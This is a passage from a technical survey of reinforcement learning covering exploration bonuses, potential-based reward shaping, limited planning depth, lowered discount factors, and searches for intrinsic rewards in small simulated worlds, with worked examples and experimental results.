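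Both methods assume that the learner can solve its whole internal model repeatedly as the model changes. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) regard this computation as the obstacle to using the methods on large problems. They replaced the full solution with a much faster incremental method whose bounds are only slightly weaker. Even so, these guarantees are for an agent with limited experience, and they assume it can do a good deal of planning.

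Kolter and Ng asked whether the bonus could fade faster. Their method adds β/(1 + n), where n counts observations, including any imaginary ones the designer puts into the agent's prior beliefs. They proved that no method whose bonus fades faster than 1/√n can be PAC-MDP. Their counterexample is another pair of arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, while the other gives a fixed reward slightly below 0.75, and the learner knows this fixed amount.

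Suppose the random arm has a bonus of 1/n and the fixed arm pays 0.70. There is about a 16% chance that the random arm pays out at most 14 times in its first 22 pulls. Its average is then at most 0.64, which is still below 0.70 after adding the bonus of 0.05, so the learner switches to the fixed arm by that point at the latest. It never switches back, because pulling the fixed arm gives it no new information about the random arm, and it loses 0.05 on every later pull.

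Kolter and Ng accept this failure, because they compare their learner with a different ideal. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities as it learns, and plans with its own future learning in mind. It earns the most possible on average over those environments. Such an agent may also abandon the better arm, if the evidence looks poor and it has too little time left for further tests to pay. With β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans for, the 1/n learner is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a number of steps of order

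(|S||A|H⁶ / ε²) × log(|S||A| / δ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The PAC-MDP bounds Kolter and Ng knew of were larger by a factor of about |S|/ε, which is 100 for ten states and a tolerance ε of 0.1. But the two kinds of bound count different mistakes, so the smaller one doesn't mean the 1/n learner is better at finding the best policy for its actual environment.

The 1/n learner needs less computation than the Bayes-optimal agent because it solves one ordinary model with its beliefs held fixed. The Bayes-optimal agent has to plan over every belief it might come to hold, which is infeasible in all but very simple cases.

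No bonus can improve much on the PAC-MDP rates in every environment. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds, matching up to logarithmic factors, on the number of bad steps. An agent has to know something about its environment beforehand to learn faster than these bounds allow.

### Planning in an average model

Sorg designed a bonus that uses such knowledge. His agent also assigns a probability to each possible environment, but it averages the environments into a single model, weighting each by its probability. The agent plans as if that model were true and its own beliefs would never change. After each action, it updates the probabilities and plans again.

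An agent that plans this way assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose one lever either pays 1 on every pull or never pays, with equal probability, and a second lever is known to pay 0.6 per pull. In the average model the first lever is worth 0.5 per pull, so the agent always pulls the second and earns 6 in ten pulls. Trying the first lever once and then using the better one would earn 10 half the time and 5.4 otherwise, or 7.7 on average.

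Sorg's remedy is to reward the agent for actions whose consequences it is unsure of:

bonus(s, a) = β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_T √(Σ σ_T²(s′ | s, a))

σ_R is the standard deviation of the action's reward across the environments the agent considers possible. σ_T is the same for the probability of reaching s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Both measure the agent's uncertainty about the environment and have nothing to do with how random the environment is. A coin that the agent knows to be fair gives no bonus.

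In the example, σ_R is 0.5 for the first lever and 0 for the second, so any β_R above 0.2 makes the agent try the first lever. One pull reveals which kind of lever it is, and the bonus then drops to zero. A count-based bonus would also have rewarded the agent for pulling the second lever, even though it has nothing to learn from doing so.

For the proof, Sorg sets the weights to

β_R = 1/√ρ and β_T = γS / ((1 − γ)√ρ), with ρ = δ / (2S²A²)

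where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. These values come from Chebyshev's inequality: a random quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². With k = 1/√ρ the probability is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough to cover every state, every action and every time the agent plans. With high probability, then, the bonus exceeds the error of the average model everywhere, and the agent never undervalues a state.

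The rest of the argument follows the PAC-MDP pattern. Call an action in a state known once further visits keep its bonus below ε(1 − γ)²/4, and let C(s, a) be the number of visits this takes. Where everything within reach is known, the agent's estimates are both accurate and not too low, so its policy is nearly optimal. Otherwise it has a fair chance of reaching something unknown, which can happen at most ΣC(s, a) times. Theorem 4.1 of the thesis puts the two together. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of optimal in the true environment on all but a number of steps of order

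(ΣC(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²)) × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))

Sorg compares the variance method with the best policy for the true environment, a stricter target than the Bayes-optimal policy Kolter and Ng use. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore lists the variance method as slower than theirs. Sorg also has to assume that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior, and that visits to one state never increase the number of visits needed in another.

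The size of C depends on the prior. If the agent treats each action in each state as a separate unknown, the bonus falls as 1/√n and Sorg's method is nearly the same as MBIE-EB. If the agent knows that its environment is deterministic, C is at most 1, because a single try reveals everything about an action.

Sorg infers from the match with MBIE-EB that the algorithm's bonus, which others had derived without reference to a better agent, can be read as compensation for not planning over future beliefs. A Bayes-optimal agent has just as little experience but needs no bonus, because it does plan over them. On this reading, the altered reward makes up for a limit on computation that matters only while the agent still has something to learn.

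The weights in the theorem are far too large to use. With five states, two actions, a discount of 0.95 and δ = 0.1, β_T is about 4,200, even though the task's rewards never exceed 1. An action with two possible outcomes would need hundreds of millions of visits before its bonus fell below 0.1. Sorg notes that the best weight in practice tends to be much smaller than the proof requires, and Kolter and Ng say the same of theirs. In their test with H = 6, the proof required β = 72, but the best value they found was 2.5. The theorems therefore support the form of the bonus, but its size has to be found by search.

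### Two tests of the variance bonus

Sorg first tested his bonus on the Chain, a standard benchmark with five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward and gives a reward of 10 if the agent is already at the end. The other sends it back to the start and gives a reward of 2. (The thesis lists the rewards as 1 and 0.2, but its totals fit the larger values.) Each action has a 0.2 probability of producing the other's effect. Always choosing to move forward is optimal and yields a total reward of about 3,677 in 1,000 steps.

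The agents had one of three priors. With the tied prior, they knew everything except a single probability of slipping. With the semi-tied prior, that probability could differ between the two actions. With the independent prior, they knew nothing about how states or actions resemble each other. Sorg compared the bonuses with two other approximations to Bayes-optimal planning, BEETLE and BOSS. BEETLE compresses the space of beliefs. BOSS samples several environments from the agent's beliefs and plans as if the agent could choose which of them holds in each state.

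| Method | Independent prior | Semi-tied prior | Tied prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 3,465 | 3,637 | 3,645 |
| 1/√n bonus | 3,462 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| 1/n bonus | 3,430 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Average model, no bonus | 3,078 | 3,257 | 3,642 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 3,651 | 3,657 |
| BEETLE | 1,754 | 3,648 | 3,650 |

These are average totals over 500 trials, with standard errors of about 20 to 50. With the independent prior, the variance bonus adds 387 to what the average model earns alone, far more than chance would explain. With the tied prior, there is almost nothing to gain. The three bonuses don't differ detectably in any column. Kolter and Ng had found that their 1/n bonus did better than 1/√n on a version of the same chain, but they warned that such a small test was not a rigorous comparison. The bonus agents also had some advantage, because Sorg searched for the best weight separately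 for each entry.

Hunt the Wumpus shows the differences between the bonuses much more clearly. The agent starts in a corner of a 4 × 4 cave that hides a monster, the wumpus. Each of the other squares has a 0.2 chance of containing a pit. Entering the wumpus's square or a pit ends the episode. The agent notices a stench next to the wumpus and a breeze next to a pit, but not the direction of either. It has one arrow, which earns a reward of 1 if it hits the wumpus and ends the episode if it misses. All other steps give a reward of −0.01. Each episode has a new cave, so the agent cannot learn from dying, but its prior correctly describes how the caves are generated.

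| Method | Best setting found | Task reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | β_T = 0.24 | 0.508 |
| 1/n bonus | β = 0.012 | 0.293 |
| 1/√n bonus | β = 0.012 | 0.291 |
| Average model, no bonus | none | 0.266 |
| BOSS | 20 samples | 0.183 |

Without a bonus, the agent walks straight ahead until it feels a breeze, then usually shoots towards the largest unexplored area. The BOSS agent turns and shoots on the first step because it has picked the imagined cave in which the wumpus stands in its line of fire. A large 1/√n bonus makes the agent turn in circles, since turning is safe and each new combination of square and direction counts as unfamiliar. The variance bonus is zero for turning, because the agent already knows what a turn does. It is large for stepping into a square where a stench or breeze would rule out many caves, though the task reward still discourages the agent from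 entering squares that probably hold a pit.

The averages cover 500 episodes, and if most episodes end with a reward near 0 or 1, their standard error is about 0.02. The variance bonus leads by about ten times that. The count-based bonuses beat no bonus by less than 0.03, which could easily be luck, since Sorg picked each weight as the best of 45. The variance bonus also did well over a wide range of weights, so its lead doesn't depend on a lucky choice of weight. The agent still wastes some effort with this bonus, because it sometimes looks for more pits after it has worked out where the wumpus is.

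Every agent in this test had the same correct prior and the same simplified way of planning. The result therefore supports an altered reward only for an agent that has good information but too little computation to plan how to gain more.

### Whether shaping reduces the experience needed

A designer may also know roughly how good each state is and can add this to the reward as a hint. The theorem on potential-based shaping guarantees that such hints do no lasting harm, but Bahrpeyma points out that it does not show that they help. He finds only partial analyses of the benefit. An early one, by Laud and DeJong in 2003, uses the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When shaping makes this number small, the learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment.

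Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They start from UCBVI, which, much like MBIE-EB, plans in its estimated model with exploration bonuses, and they use episodes of H steps. The designer supplies a rough value Ṽ(s) for each state and a factor β such that the true optimal value is at most βṼ(s). The learner scales its exploration bonus by Ṽ, whereas the standard version has to allow for values as large as H. It also caps its value estimates at βṼ(s).

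The second change lets the learner ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the best policy from a junction is worth 0.9, and one door leads to a wing where βṼ is 0.5 everywhere. Once the learner has used the door often enough to be sure where it leads, it values the door at about 0.5 and stops using it, without needing to explore the wing. The number of visits this takes grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two values, here 0.4.

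The leading term in the bound on regret after T episodes changes from H²√(|S||A|T) to

HβṼ_max √(|S′||A|T)

up to logarithms, where S′ leaves out the states the learner can ignore. If episodes last 100 steps but no state is worth more than 2, and the hints are right to within a factor of 1.5, then H² = 10,000 becomes at most 300. Removing states does less. In a maze with the start in the middle and the goal on one side, good hints rule out half the states, which lowers the bound by about 29%. Both are changes in worst-case bounds, and actual regret may move differently.

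Gupta and colleagues ran simulations in small mazes and found that the version that both cut the estimates and scaled the bonus performed best. Cutting the estimates usually helped more than scaling the bonus. The gain was large in a corridor that ran both ways from the start and small in a corridor with only one direction to explore. The hints were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors, so a designer could produce them only after solving the task.

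Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, remove that requirement. They compute upper and lower bounds on each state's value from K recorded episodes, then use the bounds to scale the bonus and cut the estimates. The gap between the bounds shrinks as 1/√K, provided the recorded episodes cover every part of the environment. On random environments with ten-step episodes, the learner had much lower regret than plain UCBVI.

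However, a plain UCBVI learner that added the recorded transitions to its own counts did even better. Reboul and Halconruy defend their method on privacy grounds because it passes on the bounds and not the data. A designer who can share the data will get better results by giving it to the agent directly than by turning it into hints.

Neither of these methods adds a potential to the reward, but Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use potential-based shaping in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*. Their potential is an upper bound on the optimal values, which they calculate from records of past decisions, even when those decisions depended on variables missing from the records. They prove that a model-free UCB-style learner has a better regret bound with this potential than without it. The bound depends on how much better the best action in each state is than the others, and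 they believe it is the first of its kind for potential-based shaping with online exploration. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the idea to continuous states, using a neural network for the potential.

Because this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies alone, its gains raise the standard for any reward that changes the goal.

### Why the departure is temporary

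Exploration bonuses change the goal for a while. In the two-arm example, the learner that knew both payoffs pulled A on its second turn because A was then the better arm by its internal reward. As the bonuses shrink, the altered goal approaches the task goal. If every bonus lies between 0 and b, the bonuses add at most b/(1 − γ) to the return of any policy, so the best policy under the altered reward loses at most that much task return compared with the best policy under the task reward. With a discount γ of 0.99 and bonuses below 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1.

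On the two arms, the learner with the bonus of 1.2/(n + 1) pulls A once more around the thirteenth turn. After that, A's estimated value plus its bonus is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is less than B's value without a bonus, so the learner never pulls A again. The learner loses at most 1 in total because of the bonus, however long the game lasts. Without the bonus, it has an even chance of losing 0.5 on every pull forever. The bonus in UCB fades less completely because ln t keeps growing, so the learner returns to the worse arm at longer and longer intervals.

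Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, considers the fading of the bonus a defect, since in a large environment such as an Atari game it may run out before the agent has explored enough. But the proofs in small environments require the bonus to fade, because otherwise the loss would not stay limited. A fixed bonus of 0.6 for pulling arm A would permanently make A worth 1.1, and a learner that knew both payoffs perfectly would keep losing 0.5 on every pull.

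## Proofs about limited planning depth

A planner that looks only one step ahead can act optimally if its reward carries enough information about what lies beyond that step. Suppose a three-cell corridor ends in a goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other steps give 0, and the discount is 0.9. The optimal values of the cells are then 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In the first cell, the agent can move right into the second or push left against a wall and stay where it is.

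On the task reward both moves score 0, so a one-step planner chooses at random. With the optimal values as the potential, the scores become

right: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0

left: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081

The scores are 0 and −0.171 in the second cell and 0 and −0.19 in the third, so the agent walks straight to the goal. Its optimal policies are the same as before. A short look-ahead alone therefore does not justify giving an agent a different goal.

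### Potentials and leaf values

Chess programs have long dealt with short look-ahead in another way. The program stops searching after a few moves and adds an estimate of how good the final position is. This estimate is a leaf value, and the practice goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1950. For a plan that ends in state s_H after H steps, a planner with leaf value L computes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴL(s_H)

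Sorg proves in Lemma 6.1 of his thesis that this is another form of potential-based shaping. If L is the potential, the shaping terms along the plan cancel as they do in the theorem on optimal policies, leaving the expression above minus L(s₀). All the plans the agent compares start in s₀, so subtracting L(s₀) does not change their order. In the first cell of the corridor, the leaf values give scores of 0.81 and 0.729, each 0.81 higher than the corresponding shaped score.

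The lemma covers only the returns of plans, so an approximate search algorithm could still behave differently with the two versions. Sorg says the algorithms he studies behave identically with both.

### Why an exact planner needs nothing more

Suppose the planner considers every possible outcome up to its depth limit and weights each by its correct probability. Let the leaf values be the optimal values V*. One step above the leaves, the planner computes

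max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

which equals V*(s), because this is the equation that optimal values satisfy. The same step carries the result up to the root of the search tree. The planner then has the true Q-values at any depth from one upwards and behaves optimally. Sorg concludes that for such a planner no reward of any kind can do better than the best leaf value, or equivalently the best potential.

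This limits what the gain at intermediate depths in the foraging world can show, because Sorg describes limited depth as that planner's only defect. Once the planner's model was accurate, a potential equal to the optimal values would have worked at least as well.

The argument holds only if the agent's model is correct. If the agent in the corridor wrongly believes that both moves in the first cell lead to the second cell, the two moves get the same score whatever the leaf values are. An internal reward of 0.1 for the action "right" would still make that move score higher.

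It also requires a potential that the designer can write down. The optimal values of a large problem may require a separate number for each of a vast number of states, and a formula with a few dozen weights may not approximate them closely. A more general reward with richer features could then perform better just because it can express more. To test whether a different goal helps, an experimenter has to give both kinds of reward comparable features.

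### Two paths to the same place

General rewards can nevertheless express preferences that no potential can. Sorg's proof of this, Theorem 6.1, uses two paths:

s₁ → s₂ → s₃ and s₁ → s₄ → s₃

The agent takes the same actions on both, and both have a task return of zero. Under any potential L, each path has the return γ²L(s₃) − L(s₁), since only the first and last states count. Under a general reward R, the returns are

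R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γR(s₂, a₂, s₃) and R(s₁, a₁, s₄) + γR(s₄, a₂, s₃)

A penalty for entering s₄ makes the second smaller than the first. Lemma 6.1 shows that general rewards can do everything leaf values can, so the designer gains nothing by optimising a leaf value alongside a general reward.

The theorem doesn't show that this extra freedom is useful. The designer is indifferent between the two paths, and so is a planner that evaluates them correctly. A preference for one path can help only if the planner misjudges what happens along the way.

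### Errors inside the search tree

Exact planning becomes impractical when each action has many possible outcomes. Sparse Sampling, which Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 1999, randomly samples a fixed number of next states for each action it considers. The size of its tree doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with depth. With four actions and two samples per action, a five-step tree has 32,768 leaves.

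Sampling makes the estimates noisy, and the maximum of noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose an agent can enter either a quiet room, where it gets a reward of 0.3, or a casino with two games that each give a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. After one reward, the agent leaves by a common exit and the episode ends. The casino is worth 0 on average. But a planner that looks two steps ahead with C = 2 keeps the higher of its estimates for the two games, and that estimate is often high only because of lucky samples. The planner values the casino at 0.375 on average and enters it 63% of the time. The agent therefore earns about 0.11 per episode instead of the 0.3 it would get by always choosing the quiet room.

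No potential-based reward can change this. Both routes begin in the same state and end at the same exit, so a potential adds the same amount to each. An internal reward of −0.8 for entering the casino works, because even the luckiest simulation then gives the casino a value of only 0.2. The right penalty depends on the environment. If the casino were really worth 0.5, a perfect planner with this penalty would wrongly stay out.

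The designer could also have fixed the problem by making the planner look less far ahead. With exact leaf values of 0.3 for the room and 0 for the casino, a one-step search picks the room every time. In a large problem the leaf values are estimates, and the designer needs some depth to correct for their errors. Sorg points out that extra depth can do harm even when computation is unlimited. It reduces the error from cutting off the future, but it adds levels at which sampling errors can build up. Using the optimal values as leaf values corrects only for the cutoff, so other leaf values may be best for a planner that samples.

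UCT, an algorithm that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, uses its samples more selectively. It simulates N paths from the current state. At each point on a path, it tries every action once and then chooses by the UCB rule, with an adjustable weight on the bonus. The bonus steers the simulations but isn't an internal reward here, because the agent's actual move depends on the averages and the planner never plans several steps ahead to collect bonuses.

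These averages include the simulations in which UCT was still trying out bad actions. Sorg calls the resulting error "search control bias." Suppose door A leads to four passages, one worth 1 and three worth −1, and door B leads to a sure 0.5. The first four simulated visits through A, one to each passage, average −0.5. If UCT takes the good passage on every later visit, the average after n visits is 1 − 6/n, which doesn't reach 0.5 until the twelfth visit. A planner that runs out of simulations before then will choose B, although A is better. If all routes finish in the same state, a potential again adds the same amount to both doors and so can't offset the bias, but an internal reward for going through A can.

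As the number of simulations grows, UCT's estimates approach those of the exact planner, and the possible advantage of a path-dependent reward disappears. The proofs show only that this advantage can exist. Sorg tested how much it matters in practice on a marble maze and the board game Othello.

### Planning less far on purpose

A planner can also search its model perfectly and still act badly because the model is wrong. A potential cannot fix this, because the theorem on optimal policies applies to the agent's model as well as to the real environment. An agent that plans all the way in a wrong model therefore chooses among the same policies with or without the potential.

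A lower discount factor can help a bounded agent. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) consider a designer who evaluates the agent with a discount factor γ, while the agent plans with a guidance discount factor g ≤ γ. The per-step rewards are the same under both, but the optimal policies may differ.

The designer could produce the same behaviour with an altered reward and the original discount. Let V_g be the optimal values in the agent's model under g, and set

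R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − (γ − g)V_g(s′)

An agent that plans with R′ and γ evaluates each action by the average of R′ + γV_g(s′), which equals R + gV_g(s′). The agent with the lower discount g computes the same quantity, so the two agents pick the same actions. Nobody would use this construction in practice, because writing down R′ requires solving the lower-discount problem first. But the equivalence means that whenever a lower discount helps an agent that plans fully in a wrong model, some altered reward beats every potential-based one.

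Planning with a smaller discount factor g can help by reducing overfitting. An agent with little data may choose an elaborate policy that exploits chance errors in its estimated model. Jiang and colleagues count the policies that could be optimal for a fixed reward under at least one set of transition probabilities. At g = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward qualifies, provided there are no ties. For g close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies qualify, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. With two actions and ten states, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies qualify.

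K, the number of policies that can be optimal under discount factor g, never falls as g rises. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take an environment in which some policy is optimal under g and slow it down by making the agent stay where it is with a fixed probability at each step. With the right probability (about 89% for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9), an agent with the higher discount factor ranks all policies in the slower environment as an agent with the lower one does in the original. Any policy that can be optimal under the lower discount factor can therefore also be optimal under the higher one.

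Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and has seen n outcomes of every action in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss against the optimal policy is at most

(γ − g)R_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − g)) + (2R_max / (1 − g)²) √(ln(2|S||A|K / δ) / 2n)

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning and is zero when g = γ. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model. It grows with g and shrinks with more data, so the bound is usually smallest at some intermediate g, which rises as data accumulates.

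The bound is too loose to use for choosing g. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can lose more than 100. At g = 0.9, the first term alone is 90, and in an environment with ten states and two actions, the total drops below 100 only after more than a thousand samples of every action in every state (with δ = 0.1).

The experiments give better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the agent 5 to 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps. The best guidance discount rose with the amount of data in almost all the environments, but its average stayed far below 0.99, the discount they used to evaluate the agent. They also chose g by cross-validation, which doesn't require knowing the true environment. They fitted a model to part of the data, planned in it with each candidate g, and scored the resulting policy in a model fitted to the rest.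 The loss was close to that of the best fixed discount at each amount of data.

They found a similar pattern for UCT, which had a correct model but a limited number of simulations. On RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover decides which rocks to examine and collect, they tried budgets of 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated paths per move. An intermediate depth scored highest with every budget, and the best depth increased with the budget. So a planner can do worse by looking further ahead even when the extra computation doesn't count against its budget.

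Short-sightedness can also ruin a policy. If an agent can end the episode now for 0.1 or reach a goal worth 1 after five more steps, it gives up the goal whenever its discount is below about 0.63. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) uses a corridor with six positions to show that a discounted optimum can miss a goal the agent could reach. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) restates David Blackwell's 1962 theorem that every finite environment has a threshold above which all discounts lead to the best long-run average reward. The threshold depends on the environment. A lower discount can offset the loss from short-sightedness by reducing overfitting, but not when the model is accurate. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study that case in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, where they look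 for features of the rewards and transitions that keep the loss small.

### Putting the missing future into the reward

A designer with a rough idea of the optimal values can lower the discount and use the reward to replace some of what the agent no longer sees. This is the method of Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, or HuRL. If h(s) is the designer's guess and λ a number between 0 and 1, the agent learns from

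R(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)] with discount λγ

This is the original task at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 the agent compares only immediate rewards. If h equals the optimal values, the two moves in the corridor's first cell then earn 0.81 and 0.729, the same scores the one-step planner got from its leaf values.

Potential-based shaping with the same h would not have this effect on a learner that keeps its original discount. The one-step planner benefited because it already looked only one step ahead. A Q-learning agent with a discount of 0.99 still tries to estimate rewards hundreds of steps away, even if the shaped reward makes looking one step ahead enough. Cheng and colleagues show that HuRL amounts to shaping plus a lower discount, up to a further potential-based change that keeps the values on their original scale.

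The price is that a poor guess can now alter the optimal policy. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall on the task exactly into two parts. One is regret, the loss from not yet having solved the altered problem, and the other is bias, the loss from solving the altered problem in place of the real one. With h = V* the bias is zero for every λ, and adding a constant to h makes no difference. If h is off by at most ε, apart from such a constant, the bias is at most

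((1 − λγ) / (1 − γ))² ε

With γ = 0.99, this is 10,000ε at λ = 0 but about 35ε at λ = 0.95. HuRL therefore raises λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent ends up solving the original task. Exploration bonuses similarly fade over training.

In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues placed a small reward to the left of the start, and a penalty to the right with better rewards beyond it. Halving the discount factor made the agent go left. At λ = 0.5, it still went left when h was the values of this short-sighted policy, but not when h was the values of a policy that moves at random. The random policy collects even less reward from the start than the short-sighted one, but its values rise and fall along the chain roughly as the optimal values do, and only the differences in value between states matter.

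They also tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs each. On a reaching task with a reward only at the goal, HuRL learned much faster than an ordinary learner or one with potential-based shaping, both of which struggled. On the hopping task, performance fell when they held λ above 0.98, which suggests that part of the gain came from the shorter horizon. Lowering the discount without the guess (h = 0) brought no improvement on the tasks where they tried it, so the agent needed the guess as well.

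Shaping even did worse than no shaping in these tests, but the comparison may be unfair to shaping. Cheng and colleagues tuned two extra settings for HuRL but don't describe a similar search over the scale or offset of the potential. Müller and Kudenko's results show that the offset alone can determine whether a shaped agent learns.

### When random play is a good enough guide

The random policy's values are often useful. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) worked out every state and transition of 155 deterministic environments, which were shortened versions of Atari and other benchmark games with up to tens of millions of states. In 104 of them, an agent acts optimally if it always picks the action that would be best if it moved at random afterwards. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used deep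 learning method, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

They built an algorithm on this property, called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one with m random playouts to the end of the episode, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. The playouts do the work of a leaf value. For episodes of T steps with A actions to choose from, GORP needs

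T²Aᵏm = T²Aᴴ, with H = k + log_A m

steps of experience. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It is often far shorter than the episode. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway it is at most 10.2.

Bounds based on the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, higher than any earlier bound that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added chance by making the environment repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. It also replaced GORP's averages with a neural network trained on random play. This method succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and a deep Q-network solved, and in none of those where both failed.

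The measure predicts the effects of reward shaping less well. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid worlds and compared the predicted and actual changes in the amount of experience needed. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for the deep Q-network. For PPO, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change would typically have been off by a factor of only 1.3.

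GORP adds up rewards to the end of the episode, so a potential that is zero in all final states shifts the total reward of every playout from a given state by the same amount. It therefore cannot change GORP's choices or its effective horizon. PPO and the deep Q-network also learn from value estimates made partway through an episode, which a potential does change.

GORP is therefore another bounded agent that only a more general reward can help. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and the task reward is 1 for a single correct sequence out of about a million. After a correct first move, a random playout finds the reward about once in 524,000 tries, with or without a potential. If the internal reward is instead 1 for each correct action up to the first mistake, a playout that starts with the correct action always returns at least 1 more than a playout that starts with the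 wrong one. GORP then needs only one playout per action and finds the sequence in 40 episodes.

This internal reward has the same optimal policy as the task reward, although it is not potential-based. But the designer must already know the correct sequence to write it. A one-step planner with a correct model could use the same knowledge as a potential that counts the correct actions so far.

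## Experiments that search for the best reward in small worlds

A designer who can't work out a good internal reward can look for one by trial. She chooses a set of candidates, runs the agent with each, and keeps the one that leads to the most task reward. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts ran such searches in worlds small enough for them to try thousands of candidates.

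### Evolution in the designer's place

The first of these experiments used evolutionary fitness as the task reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave each simulated animal a fitness score that stood in for its reproductive success, then searched for the internal reward that led to the highest score. The animal learns from its internal reward during a single lifetime, and the search over rewards corresponds to natural selection over many generations.

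The Hungry-Thirsty world is a 6 × 6 grid with walls that divide it into four rooms. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one animal to the next. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. After a drink, it stays free of thirst for about ten steps on average.

The animal was a Q-learner that lived for 75,000 steps. Its internal reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards. They tested each one with several learning rates and rates of random action and kept its best result, so no reward scored poorly just because the learner's settings didn't suit it.

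| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This was the best reward they found. The top row matters most, because the animal is hungry on nearly every step. With a discount of 0.99, staying hungry and thirsty forever has a value of −5, while staying hungry but not thirsty has a value of −1. The animal therefore has a reason to drink before it has ever eaten. If only eating is rewarded, the animal doesn't learn that water is useful until it has found the food, and the value of eating then has to spread back step by step to the water.

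Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well, and 0.04 worked best. When the penalty was too large, the animal avoided thirst so diligently that it ate too little.

The negative rewards also help the animal explore. Its Q-values start near zero, so any action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest fitness reward, positive for eating and zero otherwise, did very poorly because it lacks this effect. For a fairer comparison, they also searched over rewards that depend only on hunger and have two free values, which can be negative. Adding the same number to every reward amounts to shaping with a constant potential, so the hunger-only search already includes the simplest kind of shaping.

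The experiment doesn't include a potential that depends on thirst, which would also have rewarded the animal for its first drink. It therefore leaves open whether the animal needed a different goal or only better guidance towards eating.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for rewards in the same world using genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs. A program that read only hunger and thirst led to higher fitness than the winning reward from 2009, because it wasn't restricted to a grid of preset values. A program that could also read the animal's position did slightly better still. Adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little. These were early results from a single small world.

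### Practice before the food arrives

A second world gives stronger evidence for rewarding something other than eating. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes it in the most detail. Two boxes are in two corners of the same grid. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes one step after the animal opens it, so the animal has to eat at once. An open box closes again after ten steps on average. The reward consists of seven numbers, for the possible combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes, and the search covered 54,000 settings.

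When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best reward gave the hungry animal 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open. The animal learned to run back and forth between the boxes. This is the better strategy because the trip takes fewer than ten steps on average and the other box has often closed by the time the animal arrives. With the best hunger-only reward, it mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Other rewards made the animal open boxes even more often, but it didn't always stop to eat.

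In another version, the animal lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward gave −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for other hungry steps, so the animal practised opening the empty boxes. When the food arrived, its fitness immediately began to rise at a nearly constant rate. An animal with the best hunger-only reward had to start learning then.

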